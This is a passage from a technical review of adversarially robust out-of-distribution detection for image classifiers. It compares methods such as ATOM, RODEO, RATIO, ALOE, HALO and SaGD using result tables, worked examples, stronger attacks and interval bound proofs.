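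The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive images and labels. Researchers have used several sets derived from ImageNet instead. Chen and colleagues had already tested one of them, ImageNet-RC. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, their method's false positive rate on unaltered OOD images was 15.5% with ImageNet-RC and 32.3% with the tiny images. They attribute the two pools' different behaviour partly to ImageNet-RC having far fewer near-duplicates of the in-distribution images.

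Tiny ImageNet is another substitute for noise. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) took two later methods that train with Tiny ImageNet and replaced it with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise. The methods became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, particularly under attack.

### A smaller radius around photographs

In 2019, Hein and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 around noise on every dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used photographs instead of noise, kept 0.3 for MNIST but reduced the radius to 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

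A calculation shows what a large radius would do. Take a photograph of a wolf, which belongs to no CIFAR-10 class, and one of a dog, which does. Suppose for simplicity that their pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that they differ by 0.33 on average. The search may move each pixel of the wolf towards the dog by at most ε:

| ε | Average difference left | Share of the difference removed |
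|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.323 | 3% |
| 0.03 | 0.304 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.114 | 66% |

At ε = 0.3, half the pixels can match the dog exactly. The result may well look like a dog, in which case the classifier should be highly confident that it is one. The search is likely to end at such an image, and training would then penalise the correct answer. If the outlier is itself a photograph of a dog, training would penalise the correct answer even at a radius of zero.

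The neighbourhood can be larger for digits, because a ball of radius 0.3 around a greyscale photograph rarely contains a clean white-on-black digit. The photograph would have to be at most 0.3 wherever the digit is black and at least 0.7 along the stroke. Dark photographs come closest to meeting both conditions, and they appeared to be the more difficult outliers when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with proven bounds on confidence. For SVHN, the difficult outliers seemed to be images with few objects.

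Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same radii for ACET as for their own method, whose settings they chose partly to keep its training stable. On CIFAR-10, ACET alone might therefore tolerate a radius above 0.01 around photographs. But a ball of radius 0.01 is 30 times narrower in every direction than the one around noise, so training must rely on the number and variety of the outliers to cover the input space.

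### Selecting outliers that the model finds hard

Most photographs in a large pool are easy to tell apart from the classes, so a random sample wastes much of the training. Chen and colleagues' ATOM therefore selects outliers with the help of the network it is training. The network has an extra class for outliers, and the probability of this class serves as the OOD score. Each epoch has five steps:

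1. Draw N = 400,000 images at random from the pool.
2. Run the current network on them, unaltered, and record their OOD scores.
3. Sort the images from the lowest score to the highest, which puts the hardest outliers first.
4. Skip the first qN images and keep the next 100,000.
5. Train for one epoch on the labelled images and the selected outliers. For half of each batch, use PGD to find an input in the ball that the network is least inclined to call an outlier.

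The skipped images are the most likely to show members of a class. Chen and colleagues set q = 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100, which skips 50,000 and 200,000 images. They tested the detectors on unaltered OOD images, on adversarial ones, and on corrupted ones. For the corrupted images, they made 75 versions of each image, with effects such as blur, and kept the one with the lowest OOD score. The table gives the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate for CIFAR-10:

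| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Adversarial | Corrupted and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 96.9% |
| ATOM without selection | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 65.2% |
| ATOM without inner search | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |

Under attack, ATOM's rate is 54 percentage points below ACET's. Selection accounts for 24 of these points, and the other differences between the methods, such as the extra class, account for the remaining 30. Without selection, ATOM still has a lower rate than ACET under attack, but its AUROC is worse (0.686 against 0.781).

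Hard outliers are also not always the best ones. The next table shows the false positive rate under attack for different values of q. Since ATOM keeps a quarter of the candidates, q = 0 selects the hardest quarter and q = 0.75 the easiest:

| q | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 68.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.125 | 20.6% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| 0.25 | 24.9% | 40.4% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 38.7% | 59.7% |
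| 0.75 | 21.9% | 62.7% | 66.2% |

On SVHN, where the pool hardly overlaps with the classes, harder outliers are consistently better. On CIFAR-10 under attack, even the easiest quarter gives half the false positive rate of a random sample (44.3%), so most of the benefit seems to come from leaving out the very hardest images, many of which probably belong to a class. Hard outliers do help on unaltered images, where the easiest quarter gives a false positive rate of 5.4%, against 2.7% for a random sample.

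Chen and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which the genuine data form a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The pool consists mostly of distant outliers, with some useful ones near the cloud and some genuine examples mixed in. Their selection rule discards points that are too close to the estimated centre or too far from it. A robust detector needs on the order of d/γ² genuine examples without outliers, but only d/γ⁴ with selected ones, where γ measures the margin between genuine data and outliers. With γ = d^(1/8) and d = 3072, this is roughly 410 against 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

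Selection can also narrow what the classifier learns. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in OE, the classifier became better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise.

### Generated outliers

Selection can only find outliers that are already in the pool. A collection of web photographs has few images that resemble a brain scan, so researchers have tried to generate outliers close to the training data. Some methods generate only points in the network's internal feature space, so a pixel search has no image to start from. Others use diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. *GOOD* (2025) describes a method that uses gradients to steer this process directly towards OOD regions.

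RODEO generates outliers specifically for adversarial training. It relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image:

1. Look up words close in meaning to the name of a class, such as "nail" for "screw", and discard those that are too close. Add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Take a training image and add noise to it, up to a random point between 30% and 60% of the full diffusion process.
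3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model while steering the image towards one of the new descriptions.
4. Discard the result if CLIP still finds it too similar to the original class name.
5. Train a classifier with an extra outlier class, using adversarial versions of both the training images and the generated ones.

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues compared these outliers with others while keeping the rest of the training the same. In each test, one kind of image counted as in-distribution and the related kinds as OOD. The attack took 1,000 steps and altered both groups, with a radius of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. The table gives the AUROC without and with the attack:

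| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Mean over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.644 / 0.152 | 0.601 / 0.116 | 0.590 / 0.005 | 0.548 / 0.071 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.873 / 0.693 | 0.900 / 0.428 | 0.618 / 0.013 | 0.766 / 0.365 |
| Dream-OOD (another diffusion method) | 0.582 / 0.247 | 0.805 / 0.514 | 0.699 / 0.012 | 0.624 / 0.227 |
| RODEO | 0.874 / 0.702 | 0.994 / 0.946 | 0.873 / 0.686 | 0.851 / 0.656 |

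Generating outliers improves results on CIFAR-10 by almost nothing, presumably because ImageNet already contains many similar photographs. The gains are large for digits and CT scans, which look nothing like ImageNet images. The poor results with noise don't apply directly to the original ACET, which used smoothed noise and a much larger radius and left the labelled images unaltered.

RODEO still relies on outside data, since its CLIP model was trained on 67 million samples and its diffusion model is pretrained too. Users must also be able to name their classes.

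The group explains the advantage of close outliers with a Gaussian example. In it, genuine data have mean 0 along one direction, future outliers have mean 4, and both have standard deviation 1. An attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also have mean 4, the best threshold is 2, and 7% of attacked outliers get past it. If they have mean 8, the threshold moves to 4, and 69% get past. But the example only shows that distant training outliers put the threshold in the wrong place. It can't explain a difference in AUROC, because the ranking of the inputs is the same in both cases. The group's argument for varied outliers is stronger. Training outliers that all lie in one direction leave the opposite direction unprotected, and no choice of threshold can fix this.

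On the more usual task, with all of CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and several other datasets as OOD, RODEO reached an AUROC of 0.695 under attack. ATD, which combines a real outlier dataset with a generator, reached 0.691, so RODEO's advantage mostly disappears. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution, the gap was wider: RODEO reached 0.647 and ATD 0.548. ATOM fell to 0.244 on CIFAR-10 and 0.036 on CIFAR-100, because its training never altered the in-distribution images, which this attack also targets.

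Simpler methods distort the training images themselves. In COBRA, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues apply at least two severe changes to each normal image, such as shuffling its parts or blurring it heavily. They distort the result again if it is not among the least probable 5% under a model of the normal images. COBRA uses no other dataset or pretrained model, and they report a 26.1% improvement in AUROC under attack. *PatchGuard* (2025) describes a version for locating defects that also uses a map of the distorted region in training.

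All these methods need a cutoff for what counts as an outlier, and mistakes in setting it do more harm when training includes attacks. *FrameShield* (2025) labelled anomalies in video automatically and found that the labelling threshold affected performance under attack more than it affected performance on unaltered video. The paper attributes this to attacks amplifying the effect of wrong labels.

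## Adversarial training on in-distribution and outlier images together

Whatever outliers ACET trains on, it alters only those and leaves the labelled images as they are, which gives an attacker other openings. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use the example of a system that recognises road signs and rejects inputs on which its confidence is low. An attacker could alter its inputs in three ways:

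- In an outlier attack, a mailbox gets a high confidence and the system treats it as a stop sign. ACET trains against this attack.
- In an inlier attack, a stop sign gets a low confidence and the system rejects it.
- In a classification attack, the system mistakes a stop sign for a different sign. Ordinary adversarial training addresses this attack.

Wherever a classification attack succeeds, an inlier attack can succeed too. The top class changes somewhere on the straight line from the original image to the misclassified one. Two classes tie there, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. The whole line is inside the ball, so the attacker could have stopped at the tie. The converse doesn't hold, because a classifier that assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 may still be right, but most thresholds would reject its prediction.

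Chen and colleagues attack detectors with PGD, starting from a random point in an l-infinity ball around each image. The attack pushes predictions on in-distribution images towards uniform and lowers the entropy of predictions on OOD images, so that the probability is concentrated on fewer classes. With 10 steps and a radius of 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file, the attacks raised the false positive rate of Outlier Exposure (OE) on CIFAR-10 by up to 95.5 percentage points.

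Lyons Keenan and colleagues use points in a plane to illustrate the case for training against attacks on both in-distribution and outlier inputs. Two squares in the centre contain the classes, and two in opposite corners contain the outliers. A small network trained with an adversarial search around the labelled points withstood attacks on those points but not on the outliers, while one trained with a search around the outliers withstood only attacks on the outliers. Only training with both searches stopped all the attacks. In experiments on images, however, each kind of training also gives some protection against the other kind of attack.

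### Two searches with separate radii

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* introduced RATIO, short for "Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution". It minimises

E_in[ max over z with ‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε_i of L_CE(y, f(z)) ] + λ E_out[ max over z with ‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε_o of L_uni(f, z) ]

PGD searches around each labelled image for the input with the highest classification loss, and around each outlier for the input whose prediction is furthest from uniform, as measured by cross-entropy. Setting ε_i = 0 gives the group's version of ACET, and setting both radii to 0 gives OE. Without the outlier term, the objective is ordinary adversarial training.

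The search around labelled images covers both classification attacks and inlier attacks. If the classification loss stays below 0.1 throughout the ball around an image, the correct class has a probability of at least exp(−0.1), about 0.905, so an attacker can't push the confidence below that within the ball.

Augustin and colleagues chose l2 balls for RATIO partly because earlier work had found that, when a classifier is robust in such balls, larger changes that alter its prediction tend to add visible features of the new class. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they set ε_o to 1 and ε_i to 0.25 or 0.5. A change of length 1 could move all 3,072 pixel values by 0.018 each, or a single value by 1. For the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, they multiplied every radius by 7 so that a change spread evenly over the image would be the same size per pixel.

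RATIO runs 7 search steps on the labelled images and 20 to 40 on the outliers. This comes to 29 to 49 passes per labelled image, compared with 22 to 42 for ACET on the same schedule. The search around labelled images maximises the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. In the group's experience, a few steps on this gap raise cross-entropy more than the same number of steps on cross-entropy itself. RATIO also trained without problems on CIFAR-100, where ACET had failed.

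### Results on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Augustin and colleagues measured it with Auto-Attack, an ensemble of four attacks, at radius 0.5. The worst-case AUROC uses a radius of 1 around OOD images and averages over six test sets. AT stands for ordinary adversarial training, and the number after AT or RATIO is ε_i:

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
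|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| OE | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| AT-0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| AT-0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 | 0.836 |

RATIO-0.25 matches the robust accuracy of AT-0.5, is 2.7 points more accurate, and detects attacked outliers far better. AT-0.25 uses the same radius around labelled images as RATIO-0.25 but has no outlier term. Adding that term raises robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowers accuracy by half a point. Without attacks, OE still has the best accuracy and AUROC.

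The comparison with ACET is less well controlled, because the ACET classifier was a ResNet18 trained for 100 epochs, whereas the group's other classifiers were ResNet50s trained for 220. The larger network alone might explain RATIO's lead of 0.024 in worst-case AUROC. Augustin and colleagues also used robust accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, which may slightly inflate the robust accuracies.

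ACET's robust accuracy of 52.3% is remarkable for a method that never alters a labelled image, but the attack still changed the prediction on 41.8% of all test images, the difference between accuracy and robust accuracy. An attacker could also push the confidence on each of these images to 0.5 or below, by the argument about ties. ACET's robust accuracy drops quickly under stronger attacks. At radius 1, it is 15.0%, against 44.1% for RATIO-0.5. In an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, it is 12.7%, against 37.7%.

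### House numbers and larger photographs

All the SVHN classifiers used a ResNet18, which makes for a fairer comparison. On Restricted ImageNet, all were ResNet50s. In this table, "small" and "large" refer to ε_i, which is 0.25 or 0.5 on SVHN and 1.75 or 3.5 on Restricted ImageNet. Robust accuracy uses the large radius, and worst-case AUROC uses ε_o:

| Training | SVHN: accuracy | Robust accuracy | Worst-case AUROC | Restricted ImageNet: accuracy | Robust accuracy | Worst-case AUROC |
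|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 97.6% | 0.3% | 0.182 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.018 |
| ACET | 97.8% | 28.8% | 0.960 | 96.2% | 6.2% | 0.875 |
| AT, small | 96.7% | 63.0% | 0.483 | 95.5% | 36.7% | 0.163 |
| AT, large | 94.4% | 68.1% | 0.511 | 93.5% | 47.7% | 0.375 |
| RATIO, small | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.975 | 95.5% | 43.0% | 0.906 |
| RATIO, large | 94.3% | 68.4% | 0.975 | 93.9% | 49.2% | 0.909 |

On SVHN, RATIO's lead over ACET in worst-case AUROC comes almost entirely from smoothed noise, where RATIO-0.25 reaches 0.857 and ACET 0.768. On the other five test sets, both score at least 0.998. So the search around labelled images mainly helped with a kind of outlier that the training photographs did not include.

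The robust accuracies on Restricted ImageNet are all multiples of 1/512. This suggests the attack ran on 512 images, although the paper states that it used the full test set. If it ran on 512, RATIO's lead of 1.5 points over AT at the large radius is a difference of eight images.

### Spurious features

Augustin and colleagues explain the gain in robust accuracy in terms of spurious features, patterns that help predict the class in training but aren't part of the object. They argue that training around outliers stops these features from changing the confidence, and that this carries over to real images.

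Suppose the logit gap between two classes is s + 50t, where s measures shape and t a faint texture. A real image of the first class has s = 4 and t = 0.05, so its gap is 6.5. An attacker can change t by 0.2 but can hardly change s. Around an outlier with s = t = 0, an attacker can therefore raise the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. If training reduces the weight of the texture from 50 to 2, the gap there falls to 0.4 and the confidence to 0.60. The real image also becomes more robust, because an attack now lowers its gap only to 3.7, whereas before it lowered the gap to −3.5 and changed the predicted class.

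The comparison between ACET and OE supports this explanation. On SVHN, both methods used the same network and the same collection of outliers, but only ACET searched around them. Robust accuracy was 28.8% with ACET and 0.3% with OE, so the inner search must account for most of the difference. The comparison doesn't establish whether the search works by removing spurious features or simply by making the network less steep everywhere.

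The transfer to real images is also unreliable. Augustin and colleagues suspect that it is weaker on SVHN because the outlier photographs look nothing like house numbers. By that reasoning, it should be strong on Restricted ImageNet, where the outliers are photographs from other ImageNet classes, but ACET's robust accuracy there is only 6.2%. The weaker 10-step search may partly explain this. Unlike the linear model in the example, a deep network can also respond differently to the same texture around outliers and around real images.

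The RATIO paper offers another reason for the method's advantage over adversarial training, which tends to overfit its training images. It suggests that outliers reduce this overfitting by giving the network more images around which its output must stay constant. Consistent with this, RATIO's robustness peaked at the end of training, while that of ordinary adversarial training declined in the last epochs. A comparison with adversarial training plus unaltered outliers would help separate the effect of the extra images from that of searching around them for high-confidence points, but the paper doesn't include one.

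### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how an input would have to change for the classifier to choose a different class. For an image x, a target class t and a radius ε, Augustin and colleagues define it as the image z in the l2 ball around x that maximises p_t(z). They calibrated each classifier with a temperature to make the confidences comparable, then searched for z with 500 steps.

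With a plain classifier, the changed image is useless as an explanation. In one example, a change of length 0.5 adds only fine noise but raises the probability of the target class, "ship" or "car", to 1.00. With RATIO, viewers often see pointed ears appear for a cat, wheels for a car or antlers for a deer.

The same search can start from an outlier and increase the confidence in the class that the classifier already favours there. The confidence should stay near 1/K while the image shows nothing of that class. Once the search has painted a recognisable truck into the image, high confidence is correct, so a classifier that stayed uncertain at every radius would be wrong too. These are the confidences for one outlier per dataset:

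| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT-0.5 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO-0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | AT-0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | ACET | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| SVHN | RATIO-0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

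Averages over many outliers show the same pattern for CIFAR-10, where only ACET and RATIO avoid overconfidence at small radii. On both datasets, class features can already appear at a radius of 1, so Augustin and colleagues question whether training should enforce robustness beyond it. They trained with this radius for outliers, so some confidence may be justified on a few of the inputs for which training pushes the predictions towards uniform.

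On SVHN, RATIO-0.25 produces clean digits where AT-0.25 often produces distortions, although the two have similar robust accuracy. This supports the idea that training around outliers removes spurious features, though the images were judged by eye. The group also shows randomly selected images to limit cherry-picking.

On Restricted ImageNet, however, changing an image to raise RATIO's confidence that it shows a fish can make a person appear, because many photographs of fish include the angler. Training did not remove this spurious feature, presumably because a small change to an outlier can't add a person. On CIFAR-100, raising confidence in the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man" produces meaningless distortions. Augustin and colleagues attribute this partly to the many people in the outlier photographs, since training pushes the classifier towards uniform predictions around those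 images.

### ALOE and the status of altered images

Chen and colleagues developed the same idea at about the same time. Their method, ALOE, also minimises the sum of the worst-case classification loss around labelled images and the worst-case cross-entropy to the uniform distribution around outliers. It uses l-infinity balls with one shared radius, whereas RATIO uses l2 balls with two radii. For CIFAR-10, both methods used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in detection, and combined ALOE with existing detectors such as the temperature method of Liang and colleagues.

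In the reported experiments, ALOE improved AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 on CIFAR-100, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training on labelled images alone did worse than ALOE, as did the same training with unaltered outliers added, so searching around the outliers has a benefit beyond including them in training.

The work on ALOE also differs from the original work on ACET in how it treats altered test images. Hein and colleagues hoped that the classifier would become uncertain on them, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, so the system should accept it and classify it correctly. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hein and colleagues allowed changes large enough to obscure the subject. At the small radii used in ALOE and RATIO, rejecting an altered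 inlier would mean that the attack had succeeded.

### Methods from 2025

HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, uses separate loss terms for performance on unaltered images and stability under attack. For labelled images, one term trains the network to classify the original image correctly, and another penalises how far the prediction can move within the ball. For outliers, one term pulls the original image's prediction towards uniform, and the same penalty on movement applies. A further term for labelled images doubles the alteration found by the search and trains the network to give the resulting image the label that an ordinary classifier gives to the image with the original, undoubled alteration. This keeps the network's prediction from staying constant too far beyond the ball.

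Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD in l-infinity balls of radius 8/255. The baselines included OE, ATOM, ALOE, ATD and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses no outliers. ACET was not among them. Averaged over their six OOD test sets, the AUROCs are:

| Method | No attack | Inlier attack | Outlier attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
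| OE | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

ATOM, which like ACET attacks only outliers in training, has almost no defence against inlier attacks. TRADES uses no outliers in training, yet it resists outlier attacks slightly better than ALOE does, contrary to what the two-dimensional example would suggest. Searching around both kinds of image therefore does not guarantee a better detector, and the form of the loss also matters. HALO's results also depend on the test set. It does worse than ATD on handwritten digits, and against CIFAR-100 its AUROC under both attacks is 0.489, slightly below chance.

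Unlike Mirzaei and colleagues, who generate their outliers, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) use none in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, because they consider large outlier sets impractical. Their method, SaGD, trains on adversarially perturbed labelled images and maps them into two curved feature spaces. It treats an input as OOD if its features lie far from those of the training images. To find weights around which the loss is flat, SaGD moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most before each update, and computes the gradient there.

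Li and colleagues tested SaGD against ATOM and ATD with five attacks at a radius of 8/255, each taking up to 10 steps. The table averages over the unattacked case, the five attacks and six OOD test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10: false positive rate | AUROC | CIFAR-100: false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 56.1% | 0.791 | 76.8% | 0.801 |
| ATD | 42.6% | 0.874 | 67.6% | 0.774 |
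| SaGD | 27.7% | 0.948 | 49.9% | 0.876 |

SaGD's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rises to 32.4% without the search for flat weights and to 73.4% without attacks in training. SaGD trains with an attack called Jitter, which adds noise to the attack's objective. Replacing Jitter with ordinary PGD raises the rate to 78.7%, which is higher than with no attacks at all.

Worst-case performance is probably much worse than these figures. An attack on the detector should raise its false positive rate, but four of the five attacks lower SaGD's rate on CIFAR-100, with PGD reducing it from 50.9% to 48.3%. The attacks come from a standard toolbox for fooling classifiers, so they may change the predicted class without targeting the distance score. ATD's results also suggest that the attacks are weak. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 under PGD is 0.796 here, but 0.489 in the experiments of Lyons Keenan and colleagues,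 who adapted their attack to each detector and altered both in-distribution and outlier images. The two groups used different outliers and test sets, which may explain part of the gap.

Li and colleagues state in one sentence that ACET and another confidence-based method have average false positive rates above 60% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100. They do not include ACET in their result tables or describe how they trained either method.

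## How high confidence in the ball can really go: stronger attacks and proven bounds

The two results for ATD show how much a detector's apparent robustness depends on the attack. If an attack reaches a confidence of 0.3, the highest confidence in the ball is at least 0.3, but a better attack might reach 0.9. Only a proof can give an upper bound. The true maximum lies between the highest confidence an attack has found and the lowest upper bound that has been proven.

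*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 made an Outlier Exposure (OE) classifier 100% confident that it showed a dog. On the same altered image, an ACET classifier was 13% confident and a classifier called GOOD80 was 15% confident. GOOD80's confidence is also proven to be at most 22.7% everywhere in the ball, so its highest confidence there is between 15% and 22.7%. For ACET, we only know that the highest confidence is between 13% and 100%.

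Higher confidence on outliers lowers AUROC, so the bounds are reversed for AUROC. An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, which is too high if the attack is weak, and a proof gives a lower bound, which is too low if the proof is loose.

### Attacks that start on flat ground

Gradient masking makes testing difficult around outliers, where all the units in some layer may be off. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD stays where it is.

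Suppose a two-class network averages the 100 pixel values of a small image, subtracts 0.7, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by 50 to get its logit gap. On a grey image with all values at 0.5, the ReLU is off and the classifier is undecided. Raising every value by 0.3 brings the average to 0.8, which gives a gap of 5 and a confidence of 0.993. PGD never finds this brighter image from the grey one, because the gradient there is zero. Starting from a random point in the ball doesn't help either, because random changes mostly cancel. They move the average by about 0.017, but it must rise by more than 0.2 to switch the ReLU on. Starting with every pixel brightened by more than 0.2 would switch it on.

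Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several kinds of points, including images close to the original and versions with stronger contrast. They used Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, and restarted it several times. On MNIST they added a search that steps back and takes a shorter step whenever confidence fails to rise, since a long step can easily land in a flat region. They also tried inputs that the attack had found to give high confidence on other classifiers. For each image, they kept the highest confidence that any attack reached.

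The transferred points mattered most for CEDA, which looked far more robust without them. OE didn't show this effect, which surprised the group because the two methods have almost the same training goal. The difference may come from their losses. Unlike OE's loss, CEDA's maximal log-confidence loss keeps pushing the top logit down even when the output is nearly uniform, which could switch off more units than necessary.

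### ACET under these attacks

ACET's worst-case AUROC held up well. These are the results for MNIST with a radius of 0.3 and SVHN with a radius of 0.03:

| Trained on | OOD images | CEDA | OE | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Items of clothing | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.984 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.528 | 0.509 | 0.615 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.639 | 0.602 | 0.994 |
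| SVHN | Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.807 | 0.773 | 0.998 |

For CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.01, the figures given earlier ranged from 0.745 on CIFAR-100 to 0.912 on classrooms. Letters are the hardest case, as one would expect, since many are only a stroke away from a digit and a change of 0.3 per pixel can add or remove a faint stroke.

The protection extends somewhat beyond the training radius, but how far depends on the dataset. An attack of radius 0.4 on the MNIST classifier lowered the AUROC against clothing images only to 0.913. Doubling the radius for SVHN left an AUROC of 0.904 against CIFAR-100. Tripling it for CIFAR-10 reduced the AUROC to between 0.345 and 0.491 on the three sets of photographs, so a user of that classifier would have to trust that attackers make only very small changes.

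### The defences that broke

Other published classifiers did much worse under new attacks. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) tested the ATOM and ACET classifiers that Chen and colleagues had trained and released. The tests combined several versions of PGD, many starting points and a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs and so isn't affected by misleading gradients.

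The table compares the AUROC under the attack of Chen and colleagues, averaged over six test sets, with the range over four test sets in the new tests. The new radius was 0.01, less than a third of the 8/255 for which the classifiers had been trained, so the new task should have been easier:

| Classifier | Original attack, radius 8/255 | New attacks, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | at least 0.75 | 0.086 to 0.400 |
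| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | at least 0.58 | 0.002 to 0.150 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.805 to 0.983 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 0.59 | 0.000 to 0.021 |

The original AUROC figures for ATOM are derived from its false positive rates under attack, 20.6% and 38.7%. At a rate of 20.6%, 79.4% of the outliers fall below a threshold that 95% of genuine images pass, so the genuine image scores higher than the outlier in at least 0.95 · 0.794, or 75%, of all pairs. Meinke and colleagues describe the AUROCs originally claimed as near perfect, which overstates ACET's 0.59 on CIFAR-100. Still, the AUROC did collapse under stronger attacks for both ATOM classifiers and the CIFAR-100 ACET classifier, though not for the CIFAR-10 ACET classifier.

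They then retrained ACET for CIFAR-10 with the original code, their own network and outliers from OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. This gives three ACET classifiers for the same task, with very different worst-case AUROCs at a radius of 0.01:

| Trained by | Outliers | Training radius | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.880 | 0.912 |
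| Chen and colleagues | 80 Million Tiny Images | 8/255 | 0.805 | 0.876 | 0.950 |
| Meinke and colleagues | OpenImages | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

Training probably failed for the third classifier. Even on unaltered test images from its own outlier source, its AUROC was only 0.817, compared with 0.997 for OE. Meinke and colleagues found that training ACET or ATOM sometimes produced almost no robustness, which is consistent with the instability Augustin and colleagues had seen.

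They also argue that retraining can't have caused the poor results, because the released classifiers did even worse. That is true of ATOM on most of the CIFAR-10 test sets, but for ACET on CIFAR-10 the released classifier did better than the retrained one. More plausibly, ACET can work on CIFAR-10, but nobody should trust a particular ACET classifier until strong attacks have failed against it.

### Interval bounds

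A proof has to cover every input in the ball at once. Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit. The limits for the pixels are x − ε and x + ε. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant b, the limits are

upper = Σ max(w_i, 0) · upper_i + Σ min(w_i, 0) · lower_i + b

lower = Σ max(w_i, 0) · lower_i + Σ min(w_i, 0) · upper_i + b

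The upper limit uses the largest possible value of each input with a positive weight and the smallest possible value of each input with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of the output. These become the input limits for the next layer.

Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.5, and a radius of 0.1. The network has two hidden units and two classes:

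h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)

h_2 = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 0.9)

logit gap = 10h_1 − 10h_2 + 1

At the image itself h_1 is 0 and h_2 is 0.1, so the gap is 0 and the confidence 0.5. The limits in the ball are:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 and x_2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x_1 − x_2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h_1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x_1 + x_2 − 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h_2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Logit gap | −2 | 3 |

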